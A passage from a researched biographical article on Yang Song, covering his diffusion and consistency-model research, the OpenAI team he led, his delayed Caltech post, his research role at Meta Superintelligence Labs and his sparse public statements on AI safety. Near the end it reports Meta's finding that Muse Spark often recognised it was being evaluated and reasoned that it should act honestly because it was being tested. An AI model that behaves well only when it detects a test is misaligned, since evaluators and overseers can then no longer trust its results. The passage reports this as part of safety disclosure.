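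By 2026 researchers were treating the consistency model as one case of a broader idea. *Multi-Step Consistency Models* (2025) describes a function that maps a point to any other moment on its path, not just the end. In the height example, it could take 196 cm at t = 24 to 182.5 cm at t = 7.5. Lai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Principles Behind Modern Diffusion Models*, present such "flow map" models as the way to replace many small denoising steps. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the original consistency model alongside diffusion models, and *Towards Efficient Low-rate Image Compression with Frequency-aware Diffusion Prior Refinement* (2026) credits it with making fast, few-step generation possible.

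### The strategic explorations team

Song led a research team at OpenAI called strategic explorations. Most public information about it comes from two recruiting notices. In an undated post on X, Song sought "hardcore researchers" to develop fundamental methods for image and text generation, and described the work as exploratory research with long-term impact. In the other notice, *Openai*, Song named the training and inference of diffusion models, consistency models and large language models. The earliest dated trace of the team is a copy of this notice stored by 8 September 2024.

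The team's starting date is not public. In the 2023 paper, Song and colleagues thank "the OpenAI Algorithms team" and do not mention strategic explorations. The strategic explorations team may not have existed yet, but an acknowledgement is weak evidence. It is also unclear what the team published. The two later consistency papers fit its remit, but they list only OpenAI as the affiliation, and Song's publications page does not attribute any paper to the team.

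The team continued after Song moved to Meta in 2025. Aaron Lou now leads it, and it works on large language models, according to a copy of Lou's homepage archived in January 2026. Like Song, Lou studied under Ermon at Stanford, and worked there on data such as text, which score functions can't handle because such data have no slopes. Lou's award-winning 2024 paper estimates ratios between probabilities instead. Ratios, like slopes, avoid the normalizing constant. For example, if two images have values of 6 and 2 before normalizing, the first is three times as probable as the second, whatever the total.

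In 2021, Song and three co-authors sped up step-by-step computations by guessing all the values at once and then correcting them together until they stopped changing. In 2023, other researchers used an improved version of this method to make language models produce text faster, and Song called the result "gratifying".

He continued to work on inverse problems, which ask what image could have produced a given set of measurements. A diffusion model usually solves them through many small changes, so early mistakes are hard to undo. The method in a 2025 paper he wrote with Bingliang Zhang, Anima Anandkumar and others lets consecutive steps differ widely. According to the abstract on Song's publications page, it beat existing methods by 9.12 decibels at phase retrieval, which reconstructs an image from measurements that have lost part of the signal. This means its mean squared error was about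 one-eighth as large. Anandkumar is a professor at Caltech, where Song was due to start teaching.

### The Caltech appointment

The programme for Caltech's January 2022 symposium, *Frontiers in Computing and Mathematical Sciences* (2022), lists Song as an "EE co-applicant", meaning he was also a candidate in electrical engineering. Georgia Gkioxari, who was listed the same way for her February talk, is now an assistant professor in both subjects.

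Caltech evidently made Song an offer, though the date of the offer is not public. Georgia Tech's *Machine Learning Center Seminar Series* (2023), a notice for a talk on consistency models, calls him a research scientist at OpenAI and "an incoming Assistant Professor at Caltech". Georgia Tech created the notice on 21 September 2023 and last edited it on 31 October. The notice gives no starting date for the Caltech post.

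Song then announced in *Recruitment*, an undated notice on his website, that he had postponed his start as an assistant professor in Electrical Engineering and Computing and Mathematical Sciences until January 2026 and would take no new students, visitors or postdocs in the meantime. He gave no reason, and the length of the delay is unknown because he did not give the original start date.

By the end of 2025 Song was at Meta. His homepage, as archived on 27 December 2025, describes his post there and does not mention Caltech, where he was due to start days later. Caltech's *CMS Spotlight* still listed him as "Incoming" in a copy archived on 4 February 2026.

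Later records suggest that Song had not started at Caltech by the summer of 2026. A copy of the faculty list in Caltech's online catalog, saved on 27 July, omits him, but it shows no edition year and the list may be older than January. His CV, saved on 31 July, lists Meta as his only current post. There is no notice on his website or Caltech's that he declined the professorship or that the university withdrew it, and it is unknown whether he still intends to take it up.

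## Meta Superintelligence Labs and the public record on AI safety (2025–2026)

### The new lab and its chief scientist

Meta formed Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) in the summer of 2025, after its Llama 4 language model lost ground to rivals. According to The Decoder's *Meta founds Superintelligence Labs with top acquisitions from OpenAI and Google*, the new division brought together the developers of Llama, the company's older research group FAIR and its AI product teams. Its goal was to build systems that perform tasks at or above human level. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, put Alexandr Wang in charge. Wang had run Scale AI, which supplies training data. Weiss (2026) reports in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* that Meta spent $14.3 billion on a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI.

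Meta hired many of the lab's researchers from its competitors. *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team* (Gurman and Wagner, 2025) reports that Meta signed four researchers from OpenAI on 27 June, including Shengjia Zhao. Seven of the eleven recruits on The Decoder's list came from OpenAI, and most of the others came from Google or Anthropic. *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist* (Wagner, 2025) reports that more than a dozen former OpenAI employees had joined in the two months to late July. OpenAI responded by improving its pay and conditions.

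Wagner reported that Zuckerberg had made Zhao the lab's chief scientist. Zuckerberg said that Zhao had co-founded MSL and been its lead scientist "from day one". Zhao had worked at OpenAI since 2022. The Decoder's *ChatGPT and reasoning model expert becomes Chief Scientist at Meta’s Superintelligence Labs* credits him with helping to build ChatGPT's first training pipeline, core training methods for GPT-4, and the "o" series of models, which work through a problem before answering. Wagner writes that Zhao reports to Wang, while The Decoder says he reports to Zuckerberg.

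Song and Zhao had already worked together at Stanford, where they wrote the 2019 report on adding noise to a classifier's outputs. A year later, they and four others published a paper on graphs, which are sets of points joined by links, such as a network of friends. *Permutation Invariant Graph Generation via Score-Based Generative Modeling* (Niu, Song et al., 2020) dealt with a problem in how graphs are stored. A computer can store a graph as a table showing who is linked to whom, but the table depends on the order in which the people are listed. If Ann knows Bob and Bob knows Carl, but Ann and Carl have never met, there are three possible tables, depending on whether Bob is listed first, second or third. The friendships are the same in all three, so a model should give the tables the same probability, but most earlier models did not.

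The team designed a score network whose output is reordered in exactly the same way as its input, which guarantees that the three tables have equal probabilities. They then generated graphs with the method from Song and Ermon's 2019 paper, taking Langevin steps at decreasing noise levels. On benchmark datasets, the results were comparable to or better than those of existing models.

### Research Principal

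Song's CV confirms that he became Research Principal at MSL in 2025 but does not give the month. Çıtak (2025), in *Meta hires OpenAI’s Yang Song for MSL research role*, wrote on 25 September that Song had started earlier that month, that Zuckerberg had recruited him, and that he reported directly to Zhao. Çıtak attributes the news to "multiple sources" without naming them. The September date is plausible, but Song's own pages do not confirm it or mention a reporting line.

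On his homepage, as archived on 27 December 2025, Song described his role as "co-leading overall research" with Zhao. By July 2026, he instead listed three areas (explorations, pretraining and AI for science) and said that he helps shape the lab's research direction. The same wording was still there in early December 2026.

"Explorations" resembles the name of his team at OpenAI. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of building a language model, in which the network learns general patterns from an enormous amount of data. In the new text, Song is more specific about his work and claims less authority over the whole lab. He gives no reason for the change, and his title stayed the same, so he may have taken on a narrower job or described the old one more precisely.

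### The Muse models

Meta released the lab's first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. Song announced it on X as "our first end-to-end test of the new stacks we've built at MSL". Stacks are the software and methods a lab uses to train and run its models. Muse Spark works with images as well as text and can reason before it answers. It is closed, as Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) notes, whereas Meta had previously let outsiders download its main models.

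Pretraining is the part of the project closest to Song's listed duties. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the company rebuilt its pretraining methods over the previous nine months, changing the network's design, the procedure for adjusting its weights and the selection of data. Meta's researchers trained a series of small models and fitted a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's performance to the computing used to train it. They found that the new methods needed less than a tenth as much computing to reach the same performance as the methods behind Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's previous model.

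This work began in July 2025, nine months before the release and about two months before Song reportedly arrived. Meta did not credit individual researchers in its announcement, and Song's contribution to the result is not public.

Muse Spark 1.1 followed in July 2026, in the same week as Muse Image and Muse Video, the lab's first image and video generation models. In October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced what the company called its most capable models. In November, its *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) announced Muse Ember, a cheaper model for repetitive work. Muse Image and Muse Video are the closest of these to the work Song is known for, but it is not known whether he worked on them.

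### *The Principles of Diffusion Models*

Song's largest publication since the move is *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai et al., 2025), a textbook of more than 450 pages that sets out the common mathematics behind a decade of work. Song wrote it with Chieh-Hsin Lai and Yuki Mitsufuji of Sony, Dongjun Kim of Stanford, and Ermon. The book came out in October 2025, but a footnote gives Song's affiliation "at the time of the work" as OpenAI, so it is not a product of the Meta lab.

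Lai recalls in Sony AI's *On Writing The Principles of Diffusion Models* that the monograph grew out of lecture notes for a summer course in Taiwan. Lai approached Song and Ermon because he did not want to leave the notes unused. On X, Song credited Lai with leading a year's hard work and called the result "a monograph we always wished we had".

The book is for people who know the basics of deep learning but find the research on diffusion models scattered and hard to connect. It leaves out comparisons of results, recipes for large-scale training and advice on hardware because these go out of date quickly. The first of its four parts introduces generative models, and the second presents three ways of understanding diffusion. The third covers sampling, including how to steer a model towards what a user wants and how to produce a good picture in fewer steps. The fourth covers models that learn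 to generate quickly, and treats Song's consistency models as a special case of flow maps.

The second part contains the central argument. Researchers arrived at diffusion models in three ways. In the variational view, which led to DDPM, a network learns to remove noise. In the score-based view, which Song developed, it learns which direction leads to more probable data. In the flow-based view, it learns a velocity, which is how fast and in which direction a sample should move at each moment.

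The earlier example of heights shows how closely these are related. For the reading of 196 cm, made with noise of standard deviation 24 cm, three networks, one for each view, would ideally give these answers:

- the average original height behind such a reading is about 173.8 cm;
- the score is −(196 − 170)/26², or about −0.0385, because the noisy heights have a standard deviation of 26 cm;
- the velocity is about 0.92 cm per unit of noise.

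Any one of these numbers is enough to calculate the other two, so the three networks would have learned the same thing in different units. Multiplying the score by the noise variance, 576, and adding the result to 196 gives 173.8. Multiplying the score by −24 gives 0.92.

The three views also share a training method. Vincent's 2011 denoising method obtains the score by training a network on individual known originals, and Lai and colleagues show that the same reasoning works equally well for velocities.

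### Public statements on AI safety

Song has described some of his research as AI safety, but he has no known public statements on catastrophic risk, the alignment of advanced AI or regulation. He may have discussed these subjects in Chinese-language interviews or in the impact statements that accompany some conference papers.

The clearest evidence of Song's interest in AI safety is that his 2022 CV lists it as the last of four research topics, after machine learning, generative models and inverse problems. Caltech's profile of him also includes it among his research areas. Neither document explains the term. His work on adversarial examples, mostly from 2017 to 2019, fits it best. The research areas listed on his homepage in 2026 do not include safety.

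The 2025 textbook uses the word "alignment" in the title of a section on reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization, where it means adjusting a model so that people prefer its outputs. Developers usually show people pairs of outputs, train a second network to predict which one they will choose, and then train the original model to produce outputs that the second network scores highly. Direct preference optimization removes the second network by eliminating a normalizing constant, the same obstacle that Song's doctoral work avoided.

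Let r(x) be a number that measures how much people like a picture x. If developers want high values of r without moving too far from the original model, the ideal adjusted model is

p_new(x) = p_old(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where a larger β keeps the new model closer to the old one. Z again requires a sum over every possible picture. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x) = β log(p_new(x)/p_old(x)) + β log Z.

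The last term is the same for every picture, so it disappears when one picture's r is subtracted from another's. If β = 1 and adjustment has doubled the probability of picture A and halved that of picture B, the difference in r is log 2 − log ½, or log 4. Under the standard model of choice, people should then prefer A to B four times out of five. If they actually prefer A nine times out of ten, training pushes the two probabilities further apart.

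This technique can make a model's outputs more helpful or less offensive. A textbook section on how it works is not evidence of what Song thinks about controlling much more capable systems.

His posts on X contain little more. A copy of his profile preserves 14 undated posts, nearly all about research. One reads in full, "OpenAI is nothing without its people." Many OpenAI employees posted that sentence in November 2023, after the company's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. If Song posted it then, he was supporting colleagues in a dispute over who should run the company. That would be the closest he has come to a statement on AI governance, but he didn't describe what rules he would want for AI companies.

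The December 2025 homepage also links to "a recent interview", probably Song's episode of *History of Diffusion*, a podcast series from the investment firm Bain Capital Ventures. The 38-minute episode came out on 9 April 2025, while Song was still at OpenAI. It appeared between episodes with Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, his former host at Google Brain, and the researcher Sander Dieleman. According to Bain Capital Ventures, Song and the interviewer, Slater Stich, discussed early bets, surprising mathematics and what comes next. The episode notes do not mention safety.

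Song said in the interview that nobody had expected the equation for reversing the noise to be so simple. Its only unknown is the score. The remark appears in Bain Capital Ventures' *Diffusion Without Tears*, an introduction to the series that Song recommended to beginners.

Meta has said much more about safety than Song has. In its announcement of Muse Spark, the company reported that the model strongly refused requests related to biological and chemical weapons and lacked the autonomous ability to carry out the cyberattack and loss-of-control scenarios that the company tested. Meta also reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed in any model, meaning that Muse Spark often recognised that it was being tested. In its reasoning, the model called some scenarios "alignment traps" and concluded that it should behave honestly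 because it was under evaluation.

Such a model might behave worse when it does not detect a test, which makes good results harder to trust. In a follow-up, Meta found early evidence that this awareness affected behaviour on a small subset of alignment tests, none involving dangerous capabilities. The company decided that this was not a reason to delay the release. Song does not discuss these results in his post about Muse Spark, and it is not known whether he had any part in the decision.

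Statements by Dawn Song, who became Meta's vice-president of AI research in June 2026, are easy to mistake for Yang Song's. *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* (Hale, 2026) quotes Dawn Song as saying that "the goal is not to replace humans". Yang Song has not publicly taken a position on the question.
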